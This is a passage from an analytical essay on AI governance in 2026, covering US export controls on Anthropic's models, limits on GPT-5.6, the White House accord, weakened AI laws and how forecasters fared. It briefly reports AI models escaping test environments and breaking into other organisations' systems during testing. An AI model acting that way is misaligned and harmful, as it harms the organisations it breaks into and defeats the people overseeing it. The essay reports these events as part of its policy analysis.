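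Before the crackdown, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, came close to identifying the risk. He thought that giving officials a say in who got early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). He was broadly right, and only one frontier company was in open conflict with the administration. But he gave no date or probability, and he was worried about a different part of the order.

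The most useful signs were private. A couple of weeks before the crackdown, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with suspected Chinese ties had access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported this on 15 June, three days too late for outsiders to use it. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had cut off the organisation without any such threat. The NSA was also pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A few dozen people in Washington therefore knew which legal tool the government might use, but outsiders saw only an order about voluntary reviews.

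The order's closing provisions were a small clue. They left intact every power that agencies already had by law, so the assurance about licensing covered only the new scheme. Such wording is standard in executive orders, so few readers would have thought it significant.

Other signs pointed the opposite way. The government had approved a list of 111 more organisations for Mythos, though Anthropic later added about 50 to it. Anthropic had told officials several times when Fable 5 would launch, and they had not objected. The administration was also running a programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the crackdown showed the strategy behind that programme no longer mattered to decision makers.

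A careful outsider who weighed all this on 8 June might have called the arrangement fragile and expected any break to be towards stricter control, but could not have expected Jassy's phone call. The government, however, had known the date of the launch that preceded the call, and a launch is an obvious time for a dispute over a model to escalate.

### Did companies regain control of releases?

The talks began that weekend and had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted more harmless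 programming work. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

Around 25 June, before the standoff ended, the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied but called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the default. The government received customers' names and gave feedback on them.

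This restriction was much easier to foresee than Anthropic's. On 13 June an administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. OpenAI had already described an earlier version of its cybersecurity results as competitive with Mythos. Anyone who connected these facts had almost two weeks' warning.

In early July, after more government testing, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to everyone. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the administration had given a green light. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

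If the official was right, the old arrangement had been fully restored. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, similarly thought that the restored access had returned the market to where it stood before the government intervened. But the companies now behaved differently. Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to its most advanced models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a letter from Lutnick also recorded an agreement to collaborate on future releases. Some of this predated the dispute, since both companies had agreed in 2024 to let the government test models before release, but each now knew what might happen if officials were unhappy with the results.

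Nobody outside the process could check how far the change went. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system. Ball had used similar words in June. An unpublished rule is difficult to forecast because outsiders cannot tell whether a given decision follows or breaks it.

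#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. They committed themselves to four layers of control over their most advanced models, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

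- internal controls on what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it breaks into computer systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor to check them again
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), but it is not legally binding. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Musk compared the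 arrangement to "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each company grading only its own (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026).

The accord covers how companies supervise themselves but does not settle who may hold back a release. There is little evidence so far of how fragile it is. If a company quietly hires a lenient auditor, the accord will lose much of its force without any public event to show when this happened.

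### Broad AI laws in retreat

The June restrictions surprised people partly because governments had been moving the other way. According to an April 2026 legal analysis on Mondaq, AI governance had looked like a "one-way ratchet" two years earlier. The EU had adopted its AI Act, Colorado had passed the first comprehensive state law in America, and Canada was working on a federal law. The analysis was written after the trend had reversed, so it is weak evidence of how confident anyone was in 2024. Its account of the reversal is much firmer because it rests on dated public decisions.

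#### Colorado

Colorado's law of May 2024 covered AI systems used in important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The law required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess each system's impact and run a risk management programme. Warning signs appeared as soon as Governor Jared Polis signed it, when he publicly expressed reservations and asked the legislature to revise it.

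Several attempts to amend the law failed. Lawmakers then used a special session to delay its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and in March 2026 a working group published a draft to replace the whole law. The draft drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk programmes. It would instead give people notice that an automated system was involved in a decision about them, a chance to correct their data, and a right to ask for human review. The draft is broader in one respect, since it covers simple scoring and ranking tools that many organisations had assumed were exempt.

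Several pressures, rather than a single event, led to the change to Colorado's AI law. Small businesses and school districts complained about costs, and politicians feared that companies would leave the state. Federal pressure came later, when Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025 that criticised Colorado's by name, and the Justice Department then joined xAI's lawsuit against the law, according to Pillsbury. A lobbyist who expected the law to take effect unchanged had nearly two years to revise that forecast.

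#### The European Union

The strictest parts of the EU AI Act, which cover high-risk uses, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, by up to 16 months for stand-alone systems (to 2 December 2027) and up to 12 months for AI built into products (to 2 August 2028). The proposal would also reduce paperwork and extend some exemptions to medium-sized companies. By late September 2026 the EU had delayed some of the law's most consequential high-risk rules, according to a New York Times article in The Indian Express.

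The signs were public and came early. European leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, months after the law passed, and the standards were visibly late. The speed may have surprised people who expected the formal process to make an EU law hard to change. Needing the agreement of several institutions makes an amendment hard to pass only when at least one of them objects. The original Act took three years to negotiate, but the member states agreed their position on the delay in about four months, and Parliament endorsed the proposals by a wide margin.

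The delay did not repeal the Act, and not every change loosened it. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable* notes that the member states' position included a new ban on systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent.

The effect of one of the Act's exemptions has also changed, although legislators have not altered its text. The drafters generally exempted research and tests carried out before a model's release in Europe, which made sense when a test could hurt nobody outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. Because this happened during testing, it was unclear how the law applied. The exemption now covered a kind of harm that hardly existed when it was written.

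#### Canada and elsewhere

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of a larger bill that died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended parliament. Unpassed bills lapse when a session ends, so anyone who knew the government was in trouble could have seen that all its unpassed bills were at risk. As of April 2026, Canada had no binding federal AI law. The EU withdrew a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI in February 2025, and a British minister told parliament in March 2026 that there was "no bill at the moment".

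The end of Biden's AI order, on the day Trump took office, was the most abrupt of these changes and the easiest to foresee. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, so the exact date was known once Trump won in November.

The general retreat from AI regulation did not predict what came next. In March 2026 AI Central surveyed the United States, the EU and Britain and concluded, fairly at the time, that all three had just stepped back from regulation. Within three months the American government had pulled a commercial model off the market, which none of the laws they were retreating from had ever done.

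### State laws that survived

An observer who counted supporters in early 2025 might well have expected Congress to override American state laws on AI. The president wanted it to, his party controlled both houses, and much of the industry preferred a single federal standard.

Congress twice dropped proposals to limit state AI laws. The Senate removed the first from the 2025 budget bill in July by 99 votes to 1, and the second was part of the annual defence bill later that year. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to look for ways of limiting state laws and called for national legislation to override those that stifle innovation (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page outline of such legislation, which trade groups representing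 most of the large AI companies praised. In June a bipartisan draft proposed suspending certain state laws temporarily. None of this had become law by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month in the newsletter Transformer, found that none of the three main proposals in Congress to regulate frontier models would override stronger state laws.

The state AI laws survived in bad conditions, which by Pepinsky's reasoning is better evidence of strength than survival in good conditions. An executive order can stop state laws only if courts agree that federal law already overrides them. Congress can override them directly but needs majorities in both houses. Opponents could therefore lose repeatedly even with the president on their side. Meanwhile, New York and California passed new laws on frontier models.

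States kept their freedom to make their own AI rules, but that did not protect every rule they had made. Federal pressure gave Colorado one more reason to rewrite its law. A company that correctly predicted Congress would fail to take away the states' freedom could still have spent two years preparing for requirements that Colorado was about to drop.

### Industry leaders ask for a slowdown

Until 2026 most people assumed that the leading AI companies would keep building stronger models as fast as they could, whatever their leaders thought of the risks. Each company could say that rivals would overtake it if it slowed down. In the summer of 2026 several of these leaders began to call publicly for a slower pace.

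Anthropic was already arguing for regulation by October 2025, when Sacks accused it of using fear to capture its regulators. On the day of Trump's June order, OpenAI published a paper calling for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggested a business motive as well as a safety one, because large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones.

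From July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down. Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the head of Google DeepMind also wanted to let safety measures catch up, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang played down the danger.

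This may have been one of Granovetter's cascades, since a chief executive risks looking weak to investors by calling for a slowdown alone, but not by joining three others. But all of these leaders had just received the same bad news about their own products, which could have changed each leader's mind independently. Nobody seems to have surveyed them privately before July, so there is no way to tell how many had been hiding their doubts. The employees' letter is slightly better evidence of hidden opinion, because a thousand people are unlikely to have formed the view in a month.

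The direction of this change was visible by June. The trigger was harder to foresee, but a forecaster who knew how companies tested models for hacking ability could have listed a model's escape as one of the likely triggers.

It is less clear how much the companies' behaviour changed. OpenAI held back a model on 28 September because the model had failed internal safety tests. Amodei announced in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block dangerous training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He opposed a general pause. Holding back a model and delaying training were real but small setbacks for companies that continued to develop stronger models.

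Most of what the leaders asked for depended on government. Until a rule that binds everyone is passed, a company gives up little by asking for it. On the morning of the accord, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Representative Lori Trahan had helped draft a bill in April to require safety tests, but five months later, even after the hacking reports, no vote was expected soon.

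### Which changes were breakdowns?

Several of the best-known reversals do not qualify as breakdowns. Canada's bill never bound anyone, and Colorado's original law had not taken effect when the working group drafted its replacement. By then, Colorado had been retreating from the law for almost two years. That retreat was not drift either, because the state was changing the law's text.

| Episode | Direction | What happened to the old arrangement | Judgment |
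|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Looser | Ended in a day; not restored | Breakdown |
| Companies' freedom to release models, June 2026 | Stricter | Restored on paper; companies now consult officials first | Breakdown |
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Stricter | Lifted after 18 days | Temporary |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Stricter | Lifted in early July | Temporary |
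| Colorado's AI law | Looser | Postponed; narrower replacement drafted | Gradual revision |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Looser | Postponed but still law | Gradual revision |
| EU exemption for testing | Looser | Text unchanged while tests became more dangerous | Drift |
| Canada's AI bill | Looser | Lapsed before it became law | Failed proposal |
| State laws under attack in Congress | None | Survived two attempts to override them | Held |
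| Industry leaders on slowing down | Stricter | New public position, modest delays | Too early to call |

The second row is the most debatable. The government withdrew both of its restrictions within weeks and denies having any power to approve releases, so one could reasonably call the episode temporary. It belongs among the breakdowns because a shared expectation that officials would leave releases alone had limited them before June. OpenAI stopped relying on that expectation within two weeks of the letter to Anthropic, after only a request. The classification would have to change if a company released a model as capable as Mythos against officials' wishes and faced no consequences.

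## What experts forecast, in politics and in AI governance

Hindsight will influence what any official now says they expected at the start of June 2026. But some experts published forecasts about AI policy before that summer's restrictions, and a few gave probabilities and deadlines. Political forecasters have a much longer record, which shows how accurate anyone should have expected the AI experts to be.

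### Political experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting experts' forecasts and comparing them with what happened. Collins summarises the study in *Expert Political judgment*. Tetlock might ask whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain ground at the next election, and each expert split ten points among the three outcomes. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and the group averaged twelve years of experience. By 2005 Tetlock had analysed 82,361 forecasts by 284 people, according to a review of his later book, *Superforecasting*. About 15 percent of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of the events they considered certain did not.

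The experts beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates but barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. People forecasting within their own field did little better than experts from other fields. Some reviewers took this to mean that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, which Tetlock and colleagues call an exaggeration. The experts had more difficulty with a stronger benchmark, a rule that projected the base rate forward, which they had trouble beating on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

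The better forecasters in Tetlock's study differed from the worse ones mainly in how they thought. He called people who explain everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and people who piece together many small ideas foxes. When an outcome surprised the foxes, they changed their minds by about 59 percent as much as their own earlier odds called for. Hedgehogs changed theirs by only 19 percent as much, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction. Someone whose big idea in June 2026 was that the Trump administration deregulates could have dismissed the letter to Anthropic as an exception. The request to OpenAI two weeks later would then have surprised them again.

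### What the tournaments improved

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament among five university teams to find better forecasting methods. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* reports that thousands of people made over a million forecasts. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish rebel leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013.

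The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with online volunteers. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results. The project beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, which apparently means its Brier scores were that much lower. It also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts, who could see classified information, by 25 or 30 percent.

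Several things helped:

- Each year the project picked out the most accurate 2 percent of its volunteers, whom it called superforecasters. About 70 percent of them kept that status the next year, so their success was not mostly luck.
- Teams were 23 percent more accurate than individuals on average.
- An hour of training in probability, which the project gave to a random part of the volunteers, improved accuracy in all four years.
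- The project combined its volunteers' forecasts and then pushed the result further from 50 percent, because each person usually holds only part of the evidence.

The training taught several principles, and volunteers noted which they had used. Only one principle, starting from how often similar events had happened, had a significant positive link with accuracy. In AI governance it is hard to say which events are similar. The letter to Anthropic was the first of its kind, and a forecaster could have compared it with other export controls, with product recalls or with earlier disputes between presidents and companies.

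IARPA also chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 percent, so it would have left out a question about an arrangement with a 2 percent chance of breaking down that year. The tournament is therefore good evidence that some people forecast ordinary political events much better than others, but it provides little evidence about whether they can tell a 2 percent risk from an 8 percent one.

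AI systems have now roughly caught up with the best humans on questions like IARPA's. One won the Metaculus Cup, a contest on a forecasting website, in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

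These systems could help with hindsight bias, because their developers can give them only the news available on some past date and ask for a forecast. If a system's training data ended before June 2026, a researcher could ask it for the chance of a crackdown as of 8 June and repeat the question with different evidence. But governance questions are often conditional, such as how likely a restriction is if a company releases a model as capable as Mythos. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts in the field think AI systems still do worse than superforecasters on conditional questions.

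### Forecasts over decades

Fragile arrangements can last for many years, so a one-year tournament may be too short a test. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years from small groups of 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters took about an hour to judge which of some 20 countries and groups would openly acquire nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes to national borders. The researchers left out countries that were very unlikely to acquire nuclear weapons, such as Iceland, because including them would have made the task too easy.

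| | Changes within 25 years | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 of 42 questions (12%) | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 9 of 40 questions (23%) | 0.097 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' advantage came mostly from being better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. They also beat a rule that used the true base rate for each period, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists and others both beat the corresponding rule, but the specialists did no better than the others.

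In the study, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but their estimates of border change were too low on average, significantly so over five years. The results may differ because a weapons programme takes years and leaves traces that specialists can read, while a border may move because of one leader's decision, though the study did not test this explanation. In AI governance, a slow-moving law is probably more like a weapons programme, and a presidential order is probably more like a border change.

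Tetlock and colleagues warn that the study had small samples and rushed participants. Forecasters could also answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so they had to round anything below about 5 percent down to zero. As a result, 65 percent of their answers were zero. Surveys about breakdowns in AI governance should let experts answer 1 or 2 percent, because much of the useful disagreement may be over probabilities that small.

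People can also make arithmetic errors when they forecast over long periods. If an event has an independent 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4 percent. Some people add the yearly chances and get 100 percent, while others average them and get 1 percent. An expert makes the second mistake by giving an AI rule the same small chance of breaking down over the next decade as over the next year.

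### The expert panel on restricted releases

The best forecast to compare with the events of June 2026 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works. Its *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the general public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, from the ninth survey, of when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50 percent by 2030.

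The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June. Two days after it closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The institute decided that the order did not count, because the question was about restricting a release and the models had already been released.

The request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 came closer to meeting the criteria. Axios reported that the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office made the request before the launch, citing security concerns. OpenAI postponed the public launch until 9 July, according to The Standard's *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that it would monitor whether the case met the criteria. Its next report, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered a survey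 that ran until 7 July and did not include a decision on the case.

Either answer is defensible, though on a strict reading it is probably no. The request delayed a first public release for a reason closely related to safety. But OpenAI was apparently free to refuse it, whereas the institute's account of its criteria refers to a directive that restricts a release.

#### What one early event reveals

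Suppose the institute did count it. The panel's median expert would have given a 25 percent chance by 2028 to something that happened about two weeks after the survey closed. To see how surprising that is, assume that a first restriction is equally likely in every month until it happens. If its probability over n months is p, the monthly chance is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). Counting from mid-June 2026 to the end of each year gives:

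| Deadline | Median expert's probability | Implied chance per month |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 25% | 0.9% |
| End of 2030 | 50% | 1.3% |
| End of 2034 | 75% | 1.3% |

If "by 2028" means before 2028 begins, the first figure rises to 1.5 percent. The median expert therefore gave a restriction roughly a 1 to 1.5 percent chance in any particular month.

An event that early is fairly weak evidence that the rate was wrong, even though it looks like a bad miss. How weak depends on the rival forecast. A 50 percent chance by the end of 2028 implies about 2.2 percent a month, which makes an early restriction about 2.4 times as likely. A reader who had found the two forecasts equally plausible should now put about 70 percent on the rival. If the rival had said 90 percent, the evidence would favour it by nearly eight to one. The institute also asks many questions. If a hundred events each have a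 1 percent monthly chance, about one should happen in the first month, and people will write about that one.

The panel's median forecast was also close to what someone with almost no information would have estimated. Laplace's rule, which gave the Shah about a 6 percent chance of falling in 1978, can be applied to months instead of years. By the end of May 2026, the United States had gone 42 full months since ChatGPT's release without any such restriction, so the rule gives a 1/44, or 2.3 percent, chance of one in the next month. Counting from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, gives 1.1 percent. The panel's median therefore shows little sign that the experts saw the quarrel between Anthropic and the government as a warning.

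Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos as a sign that models had become dangerous enough to restrict. They were right about that, but the earliest trigger they thought plausible was a set of EU powers that would take effect in August 2026, and the US government acted first, using export controls. Those who expected a late restriction argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace state action, and that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its publication. This last argument fits the letter to Anthropic quite well, since the letter came three days after the launch, but it fits the request to OpenAI badly.

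The wording of the question matters as much as the answers. The government overrode a company's decision to release a model, ending a settled expectation, but the event fell outside the question because of a three-day difference in timing. A more useful survey would also have asked whether a government would make a company withdraw a model or limit who could use one.

### Predictions without probabilities

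Most published predictions about AI policy have no numbers, which makes them harder to score. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi in mid-2024 for *Governing rapid technological change*. A Policy Delphi is a survey in several rounds that maps disagreements among experts instead of pushing them towards agreement. They invited 203 specialists in European AI policy, and 29 took part. Most participants were academics, policymakers or think tank staff, and very few came from industry.

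One statement was that the development and deployment of ever larger and more capable models would be "severely restricted due to safety concerns" in the next few years. Of the 22 people in that round, ten called this unlikely or very unlikely, nine were neutral, two called it likely and none called it very likely, although nearly half thought such restrictions desirable.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that vague wording often makes old forecasts impossible to score, and "severely" and "the next few years" are both vague. In 2026 the US government restricted three models, each for less than three weeks, while AI companies went on building larger ones, so the doubters still look right about large models in general. But their answers would have been a poor guide for a company planning a launch in June 2026.

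The panel did better on a broader statement. Eighteen of the 22 experts thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. The EU's exemption for testing became such a gap within two years. The experts were more divided over whether the AI Act's approach would keep up with more capable general-purpose systems. One was hopeful because the law has mechanisms for updating it, but said past updates had been slow. The EU later moved quickly to postpone its strictest rules.

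#### Predictions for 2026

In January 2026 the website Tech Policy Press published *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026* (Branch and Beller, 2026), a collection of short predictions by eleven policy specialists, many of whom worked for advocacy groups. They were good at predicting how existing fights would continue. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI and Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union expected the struggle over state AI laws to go on. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator expected voters to blame data centres for rising electricity bills.

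None of the eleven predicted that the federal government would hold up or withdraw a model. Billen came closest to foreseeing the cause when he wrote that AI would keep advancing in areas such as autonomous hacking, though he added that most people would not follow this. Five months later, AI's hacking ability was the reason for the crackdown. Others expected little from the technology. Ramzanali thought that consumer products such as chatbots would improve the way new iPhones do and that language models were nearing the limit of their usefulness. David Atkinson of Georgetown University expected better test scores but no fundamental leaps.

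In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, six fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, made predictions at about the same time. Chris McGuire forecast that AI would rapidly become more capable and would become a leading subject of American politics. Michael Horowitz thought large binding international agreements unlikely, and none had appeared by early December. Kat Duffy wrote that the EU's high-risk rules would take full effect in August, although the European Commission had already proposed to delay them. None of the six mentioned restrictions on releases.

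McGuire was therefore right about the technology but did not name the policy that followed from it. This is not surprising, because the same advance could have led to a new law, a voluntary agreement or nothing at all. Contributors to the two collections were also asked what they expected, which encourages people to list likely developments. Asking each contributor for three unlikely events, with a probability for each, would be a better way to identify possible breakdowns.

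#### An advocate's memory

On 13 June 2026, the day after the letter to Anthropic, the activist Holly Elmore argued in *Overton window shift amnesia* that experts had underestimated how far opinion could move. She recalled that when she started organising the campaign group PauseAI US about three years earlier, AI safety experts in Berkeley said a pause in AI development was all but impossible, technically and politically. They also considered the risk of human extinction too strange a subject for a mass movement. Elmore called the restrictions on Anthropic a partial pause.

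This recollection supports the cause Elmore campaigns for. Elmore wrote it already knowing about the crackdown, and does not name the experts or give any probabilities. Even if it is accurate, the experts may not have been wrong, because Anthropic's models came back within three weeks and no government had ordered a general pause by December 2026.

Elmore makes a sounder, wider point that people judge what is politically possible by the opinions around them, and that when those opinions change, they forget having thought differently. Tetlock found something similar in his experts, many of whom remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had. The same habit could lead activists to remember more opposition than they met.

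### Forecasts about Congress

The most successful forecasts about AI policy concerned legislation. In early 2026, Leicht (2026) predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that Congress would be deadlocked until the November midterm elections, then have a short period in which it could pass a law, then be paralyzed again as presidential candidates began campaigning in late 2027.

Leicht argued from incentives. The White House wanted a national law to override state AI laws, but Democrats had no reason to hurry. They could probably get a better law from the next Congress and campaign against the technology industry in the meantime. Attaching the measure to a must-pass bill was also difficult, since a single influential legislator could block it. A child safety bill looked like the best vehicle, but Leicht doubted that it would be enough.

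The first phase went as Leicht predicted, since Congress had not overridden state AI laws by December. Leicht also expected the midterms to reveal little about what voters wanted from AI policy, because other issues would dominate. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) partly supports this. It found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests, but also that candidates backed by the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly. Democrats won both houses, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Leicht's second phase requires this, but the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so it is too early to judge that part of the forecast.

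Leicht also wrote that not much else would happen in policy before the midterms, but the June order, the letter to Anthropic, the request to OpenAI and the White House accord all came before them. Leicht made this mistake despite a very good analysis of Congress. An analyst can work out who would block a bill because it needs many people to agree. Counting votes doesn't help an analyst foresee a letter from the Commerce secretary, which needs the agreement of very few people.

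Forecasters at RAND, a research organisation, had an easier task. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reports that in December 2025 they gave a 1 percent chance that the federal government would pass a substantive law regulating AI before 2026. That took little skill with under a month to go, but the consensus had been about the same in early June, with almost seven months left. No such law passed, so the December forecast had a Brier score of 0.0001. Someone who always predicts no change would have scored a perfect 0, so this forecast alone cannot show skill.

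Another RAND question asked whether the United States would introduce new or expanded export controls during 2025 on advanced AI chips, cloud computing or model weights. The consensus was 56 percent at the end of July and 10 percent in early December. Most of that drop could be due to the shorter time remaining. A 56 percent chance over five months implies about 15 percent a month, and at that rate the chance over the last 26 days of the question would be 13 percent. A falling probability suggests that an arrangement has become safer only if it falls by more than the shorter time remaining would explain.

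That question listed something close to the tool the government used on Anthropic a year later. But its deadline was December 2025, so a forecaster who correctly saw that officials might extend export controls to AI models would have been marked wrong.

### How surprises about AI become surprises about policy

The people who made these forecasts had to judge both how AI would advance and how governments would react. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast risks to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of them were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. These are the average probabilities that the two groups gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

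| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An error of this size can ruin a policy forecast even if the political judgment behind it is sound. Suppose three people correctly believe that the government would be 50 percent likely to restrict a model that reached a certain level of hacking ability. A superforecaster who sees a 9.7 percent chance of a model reaching that level in time would put the chance of a restriction at about 5 percent. A specialist who sees a 24.6 percent chance would say about 12 percent, and someone who knew that the advance was coming would say 50 percent.

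Later surveys suggest that this is still happening. The institute's 2025 panel put a 60 percent chance on AI solving or helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. In the spring of 2026 the panel's median expert forecast that, by the end of the year, AI would have an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. That was most of the rise the median expert had expected for 2026, with more than seven months of the year left. A later version of Mythos was one of the two models that the government restricted in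 June.

Even people who expect very fast AI progress have underestimated how good AI would become at hacking. The research group Epoch AI helped analyse forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for tests of machine learning research and advanced mathematics. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, they expected a top score of 62 percent, but the best system reached 82 percent. Some foresaw that AI's hacking ability would worry the authorities, but overestimated how much companies would hold back high scores to avoid scrutiny.

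Better forecasts of AI capabilities would not have prevented every error in forecasting policy. Colorado and the EU loosened their laws mainly because of costs, competition and unfinished technical standards. A forecaster who knew exactly how capable the next models would be might well have expected stricter rules instead. Experts sometimes overestimate technology, too, as the 2022 forecasters did with green energy. The specialists expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

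Fast progress also does not guarantee a fast political response. The 421 forecasters expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4 percent. The actual figure was 0.6 percent. Some forecasters who gave the highest estimates had expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public within the year. Meanwhile, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, almost twice the median forecast.

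## Is AI governance more prone to sudden change than earlier systems?

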